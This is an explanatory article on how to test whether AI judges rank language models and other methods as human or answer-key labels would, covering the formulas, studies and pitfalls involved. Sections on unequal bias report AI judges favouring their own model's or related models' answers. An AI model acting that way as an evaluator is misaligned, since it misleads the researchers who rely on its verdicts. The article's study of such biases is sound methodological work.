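# Testing whether an AI judge ranks methods as ground truth would

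## AI judges, true labels and rankings of methods

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person or a known correct answer. Researchers use judges mainly to compare *methods*. A method can be a language model, a search engine, a training recipe or a technique for interpreting a neural network, as long as it and its rivals each produce an output for every test case, or *item*. The *true label* of an output is the score that researchers accept as correct, whether it comes from an answer key, an expert or a human vote. True labels are slower and more expensive to get than a judge's scores, so in practice researchers often use a judge to decide which method looks best. They still have to test whether true labels would have put the methods in the same order.

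Few groups test whether an AI judge ranks methods as ground truth would. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of them used a language-model judge. In 2025, 46% did and 43% used human raters, but only 16% checked a judge against people.

People use judge scores to decide which model is better, whether a new training technique helps and which configuration is better value, as Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) note in *JuStRank*. Developers also use them to compare fine-tuned versions of a single model, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. Researchers also publish new methods on the basis of judge scores. For example, the main results for *MindTailor* (2026), a system for personalised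 emotional support, rest heavily on a judge's choices between its replies and those of rival systems. If a judge ranks the worse of two methods higher, the research group keeps or publishes that method and cannot detect the mistake from the judge's scores alone.

### From outputs to a ranking

Every method answers the same items, and the judge scores each output. The scores form a table with one row per item and one column per method. An aggregation rule reduces each column to a single number, and sorting those numbers gives the *judge ranking*. Gera and colleagues, for example, used the responses of 63 language models to 500 instructions, so each judge had to score about 31,500 outputs to rank the 63 models.

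The usual way to aggregate scores on a scale is to take their mean, though the median is an alternative. For verdicts on pairs of outputs, the simplest measure is a method's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Win rates mislead when some methods faced weaker opponents than others, so many leaderboards fit a Bradley-Terry model instead. The model gives each method a strength *x* and sets the probability that method A beats method B at e^x(A) / (e^x(A) + e^x(B)). Methods are then ranked by the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses.

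In the Bradley-Terry model, if A's strength exceeds B's by 1.1, A should win about 75% of their meetings. If B exceeds C by the same amount, A should beat C about 90% of the time, even if A and C have never met. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this property as the reason a leaderboard can rank models without pairing all of them, and adds that the fit assumes an unbiased sample of pairings. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the method to Zermelo in 1929 and says Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

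The choice of rule matters more for some data than for others. Gao and colleagues found that win rates and Bradley-Terry strengths gave mostly the same ranking when every verdict was a plain win or loss. With scores on a scale, the mean did not always come closest to human rankings.

### Forms of judge

A judge that gives *absolute scores* rates each output on its own. Gera and colleagues tried three versions: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal grades from "very bad" to "very good", and the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. They also included reward models, networks trained to output a single quality score, usually to help train other models.

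In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two outputs for the same item and picks the better one or calls a tie. Its choice can depend on the order in which the outputs appear. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by giving judges pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The common remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

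Asking the judge about every pair of methods twice takes *mn*(*n* − 1) calls for *m* items and *n* methods. For 63 methods and 500 items, that is nearly two million calls, compared with 31,500 for absolute scores. Some leaderboards therefore compare every method only with *one fixed reference model*, which takes roughly as many calls as absolute scoring. Gera and colleagues used an early GPT-4 as the reference and turned the judge's preference into a score from −2 (the reference is much better) to +2 (the method is much better).

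Any of these judges can also receive a worked solution to the item. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in only 3 when the prompt also included a solution it had written beforehand.

In Gera and colleagues' experiments, the form of the judgment affected the quality of the ranking nearly as much as the choice of language model. Numerical scores and verbal grades did best overall. Comparison with the fixed reference did worse for every model except GPT-4o, contrary to the common advice to prefer comparisons.

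### True labels and the reference ranking

A "true label" is only a label that researchers have agreed to treat as correct, and some deserve much more trust than others. The most trustworthy are verified answers. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, includes 531 short questions with recorded yes-or-no answers, so grading them requires no judgement.

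Free-text exam solutions have no such key, so the same benchmark uses expert grades. Three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. On a 100-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same solution differed by 24 points on average. Averaging the three grades gives a steadier label, but the average still contains some error.

Individual human votes are noisier but come in large numbers. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the one they prefer, which is not always the correct one. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's developers announced the release of 100,000 votes. Gao and colleagues later put the total above 1.5 million, on more than 100 models.

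Running the true labels, whatever their source, through the same pipeline as the judge's verdicts produces the *reference ranking*. Testing the judge then means comparing its ranking of the methods with the reference ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, provide an unusually clean comparison because the judges and the human voters assessed the same material. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests among nine language models and had five judges decide each contest again, with the two responses shown in both orders. They fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the human votes and one to each judge's verdicts. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

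Nine models make 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reached a tau of 0.89, with two pairs reversed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each reached 0.67, with six reversed. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17, with 15 reversed, close to the average of 18 for a random order. All five judges had the same prompt and data, so a research group that picked one without testing it first could have got a nearly perfect ranking or a nearly useless one.

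### Item, level and order

An "accurate" judge can mean one that scores single outputs correctly (item), gets each method's average score right (level), or puts the methods in the right order (order). Which of these matters depends on the user. Someone who lets a judge pick training examples one at a time depends on the item scores. A company that announces that its model passes 80% of law exams is making a claim about level. Someone choosing between two training recipes needs only the order.

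How accurately a judge scores methods can easily differ from how accurately it ranks them, as an invented example shows. *Judge bias* in the last column is a method's average judge score minus its average true score.

| Method | Average true score | Average judge score | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 84 | +13 |
| B | 64 | 79 | +15 |
| C | 52 | 70 | +18 |
| D | 40 | 61 | +21 |

The judge's score for each method is wrong by at least 13 points. With a pass mark of 60, the judge passes all four methods, though only A and B should pass. It still ranks the methods correctly, because its biases differ too little to reverse the order of any two methods.

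Real judges also differ more in the scores they give than in how they rank models. Nagl and colleagues had six judges grade the same exam solutions from 12 language models. Llama-4's solutions averaged 29 points out of 100 with Opus 4.7 as judge and 52 with Qwen3.5-397B. Overall pass rates ranged from 58% to 88% depending on the judge. The order of the 12 models changed little, with a tau between 0.79 and 0.85 for each of the other five judges against the main one, which means that about five to seven of the 66 pairs of models were reversed.

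That result is weaker than it may look, because it compares judges with another judge rather than with people. Only 15 of the 45 solutions that people graded came from language models, far too few to build a human ranking of 12 models, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have ranked the models as the judges did. The human grades can still be used to check individual scores and how generous each judge was overall. On those 15 solutions, the main judge's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.64 and were half a point lower on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 18 points too generously.

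A judge's agreement with individual labels also doesn't determine how well it ranks methods, because the ranking depends on how its errors are spread across methods as well as how many it makes. Han and Kim's two best judges agreed only modestly with individual votes (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they ordered 34 of 36 pairs of methods as the voters did.

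Studies often confuse a judge's agreement with true labels with its ability to rank methods correctly. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that studies of judge validity variously report correlations with human ratings, rank correlations between systems, agreement with pairwise preferences and agreement with pooled human labels. Of these, only the rank correlation between systems measures the order of methods. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports that its judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers and agreed well with four other judges. The developers take the agreement between judges as a sign that the ranking of methods does not depend on the judge. But all 300 answers came from one model, GPT-5.2, so they cannot show whether the judge treats different methods alike.

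Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) are in a similar position in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*. They used GPT-4.1-mini to grade how well 20 language models fill gaps in stories. Their most striking finding is that the small Gemma-2-2B, at 4.02 out of 5, beats LLaMA-3.3-70B, at 3.71. To check the judge, they compared its scores on 300 single completions with those of two human annotators and found correlations of about 0.60 and 0.56. That is respectable item-level evidence for such a subjective task, but it does little to show whether human graders would also have ranked Gemma-2-2B above LLaMA-3.3-70B.

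### Early history

Researchers on search engines met this problem long before language models. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (Roitero, 2020) traces the field's use of test collections to the late 1950s. A test collection consists of documents, topics to search for, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has used this approach in a yearly competition since 1992. Teams submit search results, assessors read the top documents from all the submissions, and the organisers rank the systems by how well they retrieved the relevant ones.

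Assessors disagree about relevance, and early critics worried that this made the rankings of systems arbitrary. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute behind TREC, describe a check that used three independent sets of judgements on 48 topics. Swapping one assessor's judgements for another's changed the systems' scores but hardly changed their order.

In *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) ranked systems without using assessors at all. They pooled the top documents from all systems, randomly marked some as "relevant", in about the proportion that assessors usually find, and ranked the systems against these labels. The resulting order resembled the official one. Across five years of TREC data, one version of the method reached a tau between 0.39 and 0.52. However, it ranked the best systems among the poor ones.

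Aslam and Savell explained why two years later, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*. They scored each system only by how much its results overlapped with those of the other systems, ignoring relevance, and got almost the same ranking as the random labels gave (a tau of 0.75 to 0.86 between the two). A document that many systems retrieve is more likely to land in the random selection, so the method measured what they called "popularity" instead of "performance". Most ordinary systems are both popular and decent, which produced the correlation with the ranking from human assessments. Excellent systems find documents that others miss, and they scored lower for it. This was an early warning that a clearly positive rank correlation can come from something other than quality. The method kept a modest use. Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance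 Assessments*, revisited it to give competitors a "system ranking forecast" before the human assessments were in.

Machine translation researchers have ranked systems since 2002 with BLEU, a metric that scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. Yang and colleagues found BLEU in 81.5% of the translation papers they examined. They also found that COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, has been the second most common metric since 2022. Such metrics need a reference text that a good output should resemble. An open-ended request to a chatbot has many good answers that share few words, and Zheng and colleagues dismissed BLEU and similar metrics for judging such answers.

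"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) made language-model judges common. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. These often-quoted figures measure agreement on individual pairs of answers. For rankings, the paper plots average win rates for six models on MT-Bench and nine on Chatbot Arena, and the judges' curves lie close to the human ones. But the six MT-Bench models ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, to GPT-4, so even a fairly crude judge could have put most of them in the right order.

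## How errors on single answers change a ranking

A wrong verdict on a single answer always lowers a judge's item-level agreement, but it changes the ranking only if it helps to move one method's average score past another's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out when errors change the ranking in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, for the simplest kind of scoring, where an output is correct or incorrect and the judge accepts or rejects it. The same framework covers safety tests, where an output is safe or unsafe, and comparisons, where it wins or loses.

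### The judge-bias formula

Three numbers describe how a judge treats one method:

- *b* is the method's true score, the share of its outputs that are correct.
- *p*, the true positive rate, is the share of its correct outputs that the judge accepts.
- *q*, the true negative rate, is the share of its incorrect outputs that the judge rejects.

The same judge can have a different *p* and *q* for each method, even with the same prompt and items, and these differences can put the methods in the wrong order.

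A judge accepts some outputs rightly (a share *bp* of the total) and some wrongly (a share (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)). The method's judge score is the sum of the two. Subtracting the true score *b* gives the judge bias:

judge bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

The first term counts wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct outputs that it rejects. The two kinds of error offset each other, so a judge can misgrade many of a method's outputs and still get the method's average right.

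The gap between two methods' judge scores equals the true gap plus the difference between the judge's biases toward them. Equal biases cancel, however large they are. If the biases favour the weaker method by more than the true gap, the judge ranks it higher, and adding more items will not correct the order.

It doesn't take a bad judge to do this. In the following invented example, A is truly better than B by four points.

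| Method | *b* | *p* | *q* | Judge score | Judge bias | Agreement with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.660 | −0.040 | 90.0% |
| B | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.695 | +0.035 | 89.9% |

Suppose methods A and B each produce 1,000 outputs. A gets 700 right. The judge rejects 70 of those and accepts 30 of the 300 wrong ones, so A scores 660. B gets 660 right. The judge rejects 33 of those and accepts 68 of the 340 wrong ones, so B scores 695. The judge made 100 mistakes on A and 101 on B, but it ranks B above A because most of the mistakes on A lowered its score and most of those on B raised it.

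A researcher who checked this judge's agreement separately for each method would find nothing wrong. Correcting for chance wouldn't reveal the problem either, because Cohen's kappa is 0.77 for both methods. To find it, the researcher would have to separate the two kinds of error or compare each method's average judge score with its average true score.

### Errors that leave the order intact

A much worse judge can still rank the methods correctly if its error rates are the same for every method. With *p* = *q* = 0.65, the judge is wrong 35% of the time, but the score it gives a method is 0.35 + 0.3*b*, which rises with *b*. A gets 0.560 and B gets 0.548.

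The biases in this case differ (−0.14 for A and −0.112 for B), but by less than the true gap, so the judge still ranks A and B in the correct order. If *p* and *q* are the same for all methods, the judge multiplies every true gap by *p* + *q* − 1, which preserves the order as long as that factor is positive.

The judge shrinks a difference of 4 points to 1.2, which is harder to detect because the random variation from one item to the next stays about as large. Suppose a researcher tests each method on its own random sample and wants the gap to be twice its standard error. That takes about 1,100 items per method with true labels and about 13,700 with this judge. Judge scores are often cheap enough to collect that many, if enough items exist.

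Dorner and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. They simulated a judge that gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. They then graded each model's answers by whether they matched the judge's. The resulting ranking was almost identical to the ranking based on the correct answers.

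### Judges weaker than the methods they grade

In practice, AI judges tend to fail on the same questions as other models, and often in the same way, so their errors aren't random. In the extreme case, these shared errors reverse the ranking.

Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each method's answers with its own, and every method correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some more. On the questions the judge gets right, every method matches it. On the others, a method matches the judge only when it is also wrong. Each method's judge score therefore equals the judge's accuracy plus the method's own error rate. If the judge is 80% accurate and three methods are 85%, 90% and 95% accurate, their judge scores are 95%, 90% and 85%. The judge reverses the ranking because more accurate methods disagree with it more often.

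In the formula, *q* is zero because every wrong answer a method gives is also the judge's answer, so the judge never rejects one. The judge's agreement with the truth is still 80% for all three methods.

No real judge is strictly worse than every model it grades, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that come fairly close. When one classifier beats another on real data, the weaker one is rarely right on questions the stronger one gets wrong. To show the effect on MMLU, they replaced the answer key with GPT-4's answers, 84% of which are correct, and graded Claude Sonnet and several imaginary models against it. They built the imaginary models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes, so each was better than the original, yet GPT-4's key badly distorted the order. In a more realistic test, they used answers from Llama-3-70B (79% correct) to grade the ten best models on HELM,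 a public leaderboard, as of July 2024. The resulting order wasn't fully reversed, but it was still far from the true one.

A judge with 60% accuracy and random errors ranked models nearly perfectly, while one with 84% accuracy and shared errors did not. This is probably the clearest evidence that accuracy is the wrong measure of a judge when the goal is a ranking.

Two things make the reversal weaker in practice. When a question has more than two possible answers, a method and the judge can give different wrong answers, and the judge then correctly rejects the method's answer. Some judges can also recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, for example because checking a solution is easier than finding one, whereas the argument assumes that the judge grades by what it would have answered itself.

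### How large a gap is safe

Researchers often know only a judge's agreement rate, *r*, which Dorner and colleagues show guarantees little. A share 1 − *r* of the verdicts on a method are wrong, and these errors can all go the same way, so the bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. Two methods can have opposite biases, so without further assumptions their order is guaranteed to be correct only if the true gap between them exceeds 2(1 − *r*).

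A judge that judges 90% of each method's outputs correctly can still reverse the ranking of two methods with true scores of 0.95 and 0.80. If its only errors are rejecting correct outputs from the better method and accepting wrong outputs from the weaker one, their scores become 0.85 and 0.90, and the better method trails by 5 points instead of leading by 15.

GPT-4 is often quoted as agreeing with human choices on MT-Bench 85% of the time. If it agreed that often for every model, the order would be guaranteed only for models more than 30 points apart. The best models usually differ by a few points at most. To guarantee the order of two models that are two points apart, the judge would need to agree with humans more than 99% of the time on each model.

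This bound is a worst case, and real judges usually do much better. Their errors go in both directions for every method, so the methods' biases differ by less than the maximum. In the example of A and B, they differed by 7.5 points out of a possible 20. Han and Kim's two best judges were far below 99% agreement and still ranked almost as the voters did. A judge with 90% agreement may still rank methods well, but the 90% alone isn't a reason to trust its ranking.

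Given enough items, a judge will rank all the methods correctly if its bias for every method is smaller than half the smallest true gap between any two methods. But checking this requires true labels for every method. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the method it grades can at most halve the number of true labels needed to correct the judge's score.

### Bias and decisiveness in real judges

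JuStRank, by Gera and colleagues, is the largest study of these effects in real judges. It ranked 63 language models on 500 instructions, using ten language models as judges, each with four prompts, and eight reward models. These 48 judge configurations produced about 1.5 million scores. The reference ranking included 59 of the 63 models and came from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena contests on difficult English prompts.

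The best configuration was Qwen2.5-72B giving verbal grades, with a tau of 0.83. Fifty-nine models make 1,711 pairs, so even this judge ordered roughly 150 pairs wrongly. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well (0.82). Mistral-Large reached 0.81 with verbal grades but only 0.37 when its score was the probability of a "yes".

Some of the 150 reversed pairs may not be due to the judge's errors. The human voters saw different prompts and responses from the ones the judges scored, because the Chatbot Arena data didn't include the text. Gera and colleagues assume that the two sets of prompts are similar enough, which is plausible because the 500 instructions were meant to match the Arena prompts. Still, even a perfect judge would probably not have reached a tau of 1.

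They also compared their results with RewardBench, a popular item-level benchmark that tests how often a judge picks the better of two responses. Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed slightly and developers of reward models try to do well on RewardBench, so some models may be overfitted to it. But Gao and colleagues found the same mismatch in their own experiments.

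Item-level benchmarks rank judges differently. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three such benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they are objectively correct answers. A research group could easily choose a different judge depending on which benchmark it consulted.

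To find out why some judges rank better than others, Gera and colleagues compared each judge's win rates for pairs of models with the human win rates. They measured a judge's bias toward a model as the average difference between these win rates over all the model's opponents. Some biases were common to most judges. Most judges overrated Athene-70B so strongly that they often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but the median judge put it 38th. Averaging the scores of several judges would not remove these errors, because the judges share them.

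They also found that many judges exaggerate the differences between models. If people preferred one model to another in 80% of contests, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it in more than 90%. Gera and colleagues call this *decisiveness* and measure it with a number, *α*, by fitting a curve that relates each judge's win rates to the human ones. An *α* of 1 means the judge neither exaggerates nor understates the differences, and higher values mean more exaggeration. Most judges were above 1, and GPT-4o with verbal grades reached 5.5.

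Decisiveness is a kind of bias because it raises the scores of strong models and lowers those of weak ones, but it doesn't harm the order. Unlike the 65% judge, which narrows the gaps between methods, a decisive judge widens them, making them easier to detect with few items. Gera and colleagues therefore subtracted the effect of decisiveness before measuring how much a judge's remaining biases varied from model to model.

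Across the 48 configurations, the quality of the ranking, measured by tau, had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with the spread of the remaining biases. The two traits were almost unrelated to each other (−0.07). Llama-3.1-8B reporting the probability of "yes" had the smallest spread, but it was also the least decisive configuration, barely distinguishing good models from bad ones, and reached a tau of only 0.74.

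By contrast, how closely a judge reproduced the human win rates only weakly predicted how accurate its ranking was. The squared error of its win rates had a correlation of only −0.19 with tau, because much of that error came from the judge preferring the same methods as humans did, but by wider margins.

Judges may be so decisive because they detect strong models by superficial signs and favour them too consistently. Or they may seem decisive because the human win rates, which mix the tastes of many voters, are too moderate. Gera and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, though they note that the large differences between judges support the first.

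### Good at ranking translators, poor at grading passages

The yearly WMT conference on machine translation tests automatic metrics on whole translation systems and on single passages. In 2025 the two tests had very different winners. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 metrics with human ratings of about 20 translation systems in each language pair. The system-level score measures how well a metric reproduces the human verdict on which of two systems is better, and the confidence of that verdict. The passage-level score measures how often the metric orders two translations of the same passage as the human rater did. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations.

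| Metric | How it works | System level | Passage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model with a prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Language model with a prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity in meaning to a reference translation | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with a reference translation | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the translation, without the original | 0.572 | 0.494 |

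GPT-4.1 tied for first place at ranking translation systems, but on single passages it was in the 18th group, behind chrF, which does little more than count matching letters. It was also slightly behind Sentinel-cand, a deliberately limited metric that the organisers included to warn of problems. Sentinel-cand can't measure whether a translation is faithful because it isn't given the original text.

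The formula suggests the most likely explanation. GPT-4.1's scores for single passages were noisy, but its errors fell fairly evenly on all systems and mostly averaged out. Sentinel-cand's scores were no noisier, but its errors did not average out, presumably because it consistently gave higher scores to systems that write fluently, whether or not they translate correctly.

The older metrics' strong passage-level results call for some caution. They surprised Lavie and colleagues, who had seen trained metrics win in recent years. The researchers suspect the cause was the test material, which was harder and had fewer, longer passages per language. They checked whether their system-level measure was responsible by switching to a simpler one, and the scores hardly changed. In the two language pairs without reference translations, GPT-4.1 was near the top at both levels, so the contrast was weaker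 there.

A judge with a high average over 20 systems of mixed quality may still be unable to separate the best ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested four language models on marking errors in translations that several people had already annotated. For major errors, the models' markings matched the human ones nearly as well as two humans' markings matched each other (0.31 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.45). For minor errors, the models did much worse (0.12 to 0.17, against 0.33). Almaghout and colleagues point out that as translation systems improve, closely ranked systems increasingly differ in their minor errors. A judge that overlooks minor errors will overrate a system that makes mostly those, and may rank it above one that makes fewer of them.

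### Where unequal bias comes from

The most direct source of ranking errors is a judge's preference for its own answers. If GPT-4o judges a set of models that includes GPT-4o, any such preference raises GPT-4o's score without changing the others.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight models' answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge favoured its own answers, including the judges whose answers were among the weakest. Differences in answer quality, order of presentation and medical specialty didn't explain the effect, which occurred without the judges being told which answer was theirs. A shift of more than one position is enough to swap neighbours in the ranking. Because the study compared judges with each other and not with true labels, it can't show whose placement was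 right.

Gera and colleagues did compare judges with people, and their results are more mixed. In 20 of their configurations, the judge's own model was among those it ranked. The judge significantly overrated its own model in four of these, by 9 to 16 percentage points of win rate. All four used either Llama-3-70B or Llama-3.1-70B, but neither model showed this preference with other prompts. Self-preference can be large enough to reverse a ranking, but it depends on the model and the prompt, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

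Removing the judge's own model from the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge can also favor related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. When models built on Qwen judged one another, nine of the 12 pairings showed a positive bias. GPT-4o had a relatively low preference even for its own outputs.

Such figures may not show bias, since a judge may favour a related model because that model is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how earlier researchers have separated bias from quality, either by using tasks with verifiable answers or by adjusting for the quality of each output. It also describes a possible cause of the bias. A judge may prefer text that it finds predictable, and it is likely to find text from its own family predictable. To test this, the study recorded the probability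 that the judge assigned to each response and checked how much the family preference changed after accounting for that probability.

Length and style can have the same effect without any family relationship. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that judges prefer longer outputs and outputs with lists, regardless of quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) adds emotional tone to the traits that influence judges. A preference for length favors no method if all methods produce equally long answers. But if one training recipe makes a model wordier, that model gains points for it on almost every item.

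Length bias may be a smaller problem than it used to be. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length between the two answers. On MT-Bench it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, while they describe the effects reported in 2023 as large. But they used only one judging prompt, and MT-Bench's answers come from six early models, so a judge could still favour a new method that writes three times as much as its rivals.

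The order in which the answers appear still sways some judges strongly. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each almost equally often. This is one of the easier problems to handle in a ranking, because if every method appears in each position equally often, the errors affect all methods about equally and mainly shrink the gaps between them. But if a research group always shows its own method in the favoured position, that method gets an advantage on every item, and collecting more items won't remove it.

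## Choosing the methods, the items and the reference labels

The same judge can get a high or a low tau depending on which methods researchers rank, which items they use and who supplies the labels. Researchers should settle all three before they compute anything, because otherwise they can keep adjusting the test until the judge passes.

### Which methods to rank

A test with very few methods is easy to pass by luck. Four methods can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a judge that ranks them at random gets a perfect tau about 4% of the time. The number of methods also determines how much a single mistake lowers tau and how many mistakes a threshold such as 0.9 allows.

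| Methods | Pairs | Drop in tau per reversed pair | Reversed pairs allowed at tau ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.056 | 1 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.011 | 9 |
| 59 | 1,711 | 0.001 | 85 |

Even with nine methods, tau alone may not show whether a judge favours particular methods or is merely noisy. Han and Kim, who ranked nine models, simulated judges that disagreed with human voters as often as their five real judges did, but at random. Each real judge's tau fell within the range covering 95% of the simulated results.

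A small set of methods can also make a ranking look more robust than it is. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which both crowdworkers and experts had compared the outputs of six models. The two groups produced the same ranking, but switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 38% chance that those two would have swapped places and a 28% chance of any change in the ranking. If ten models covered the same range of win rates, the chance of a change would be 86%, and with 20 it would be nearly certain. These projections assume that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, which six models are barely enough to confirm. Still, a perfect tau on six models is clearly weak evidence about a leaderboard of 50.

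The methods should resemble the ones the judge will later rank, both in how they work and in how close they are in quality, because widely spaced methods inflate tau. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new assessors relabel a collection of search results. Many keyword-based systems kept their places in the ranking, while systems that used a language model, or had learned from one, moved the most. A test with only keyword systems would therefore have missed most of the instability.

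A research group that wants to compare versions of its own chatbot learns little from a judge's tau on 20 unrelated chatbots. A better test would have the judge rank the group's own past versions, including some that changed the length or style of the answers. If the judge will later grade models from its own family, the test should include some of those too.

### Which items to use

All methods should answer the same items, so that hard items lower every method's score instead of only one. In the earlier example, testing methods A and B on separate random samples took about 1,100 items per method. If they share items, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of those items, about 500 are enough.

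The judge should also score the same outputs that people labelled. When a judge's scores on a fixed set of prompts disagree with a public leaderboard, the judge may be wrong, but the leaderboard's voters may also have asked different questions or used a different version of a model. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right, look up the outputs on which the judge and people disagreed, or calculate how often the judge accepts each method's wrong answers. JuStRank has this weakness, but Han and Kim's study doesn't. A low tau is hard to interpret when there is such a mismatch, though a high one is still encouraging.

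The items should cover the uses researchers intend for the judge, including the languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, and took its preferences as correct. Other researchers had found that judges agree less with people when scoring text in Bengali and Odia. Good results in English, where developers have tested judges most, don't show that a judge will agree with people in those languages.

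Researchers who adjust the judge's prompt need one set of items for adjusting it and another for testing the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends that the two sets have no items in common. Researchers also need separate items for choosing a judge. If a group tries 48 configurations and reports the best tau, part of that tau is luck, and the group can measure how much only by testing the chosen configuration on new items.

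### What different labels measure

*Verified answers* measure only correctness. Most of the noise comes from the limited number of items and any mistakes in the answer key. Soboroff (2024) points out in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a score against an answer key measures agreement with the key, "not with respect to the universe". A judge that ranks models well on maths problems may still rank them badly on the tone or usefulness of their advice. Norman and colleagues found that a judge can do well on one kind of label and badly on another, so a judge for general use should pass the test on at least two kinds.

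*Expert labels* can cover qualities that no answer key captures, but experts are scarce and often disagree. In Jha's main dataset, two experts who compared the same pair of answers gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that a median of three experts checked the judges in 49 health studies, and that 13 of those studies used no experts.

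*Crowd votes* measure preference, which may have little to do with accuracy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers. They reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in public preference datasets, where guessing between two answers would give about 50%. A judge can therefore agree with such votes fairly often without assessing the content.

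Experts and crowdworkers differ in their preferences as well as in how noisy they are. Jha found 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, and the groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A group that wants to know which model gives better medical advice should therefore pay for experts, even though its judge would probably score higher against the crowd.

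Recording why people chose a label also helps. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) used a search collection whose assessors had highlighted every relevant passage. The highlights let them check whether a language model that called a document relevant could also find the relevant part. The models often struggled when that part was a short passage in a long document.

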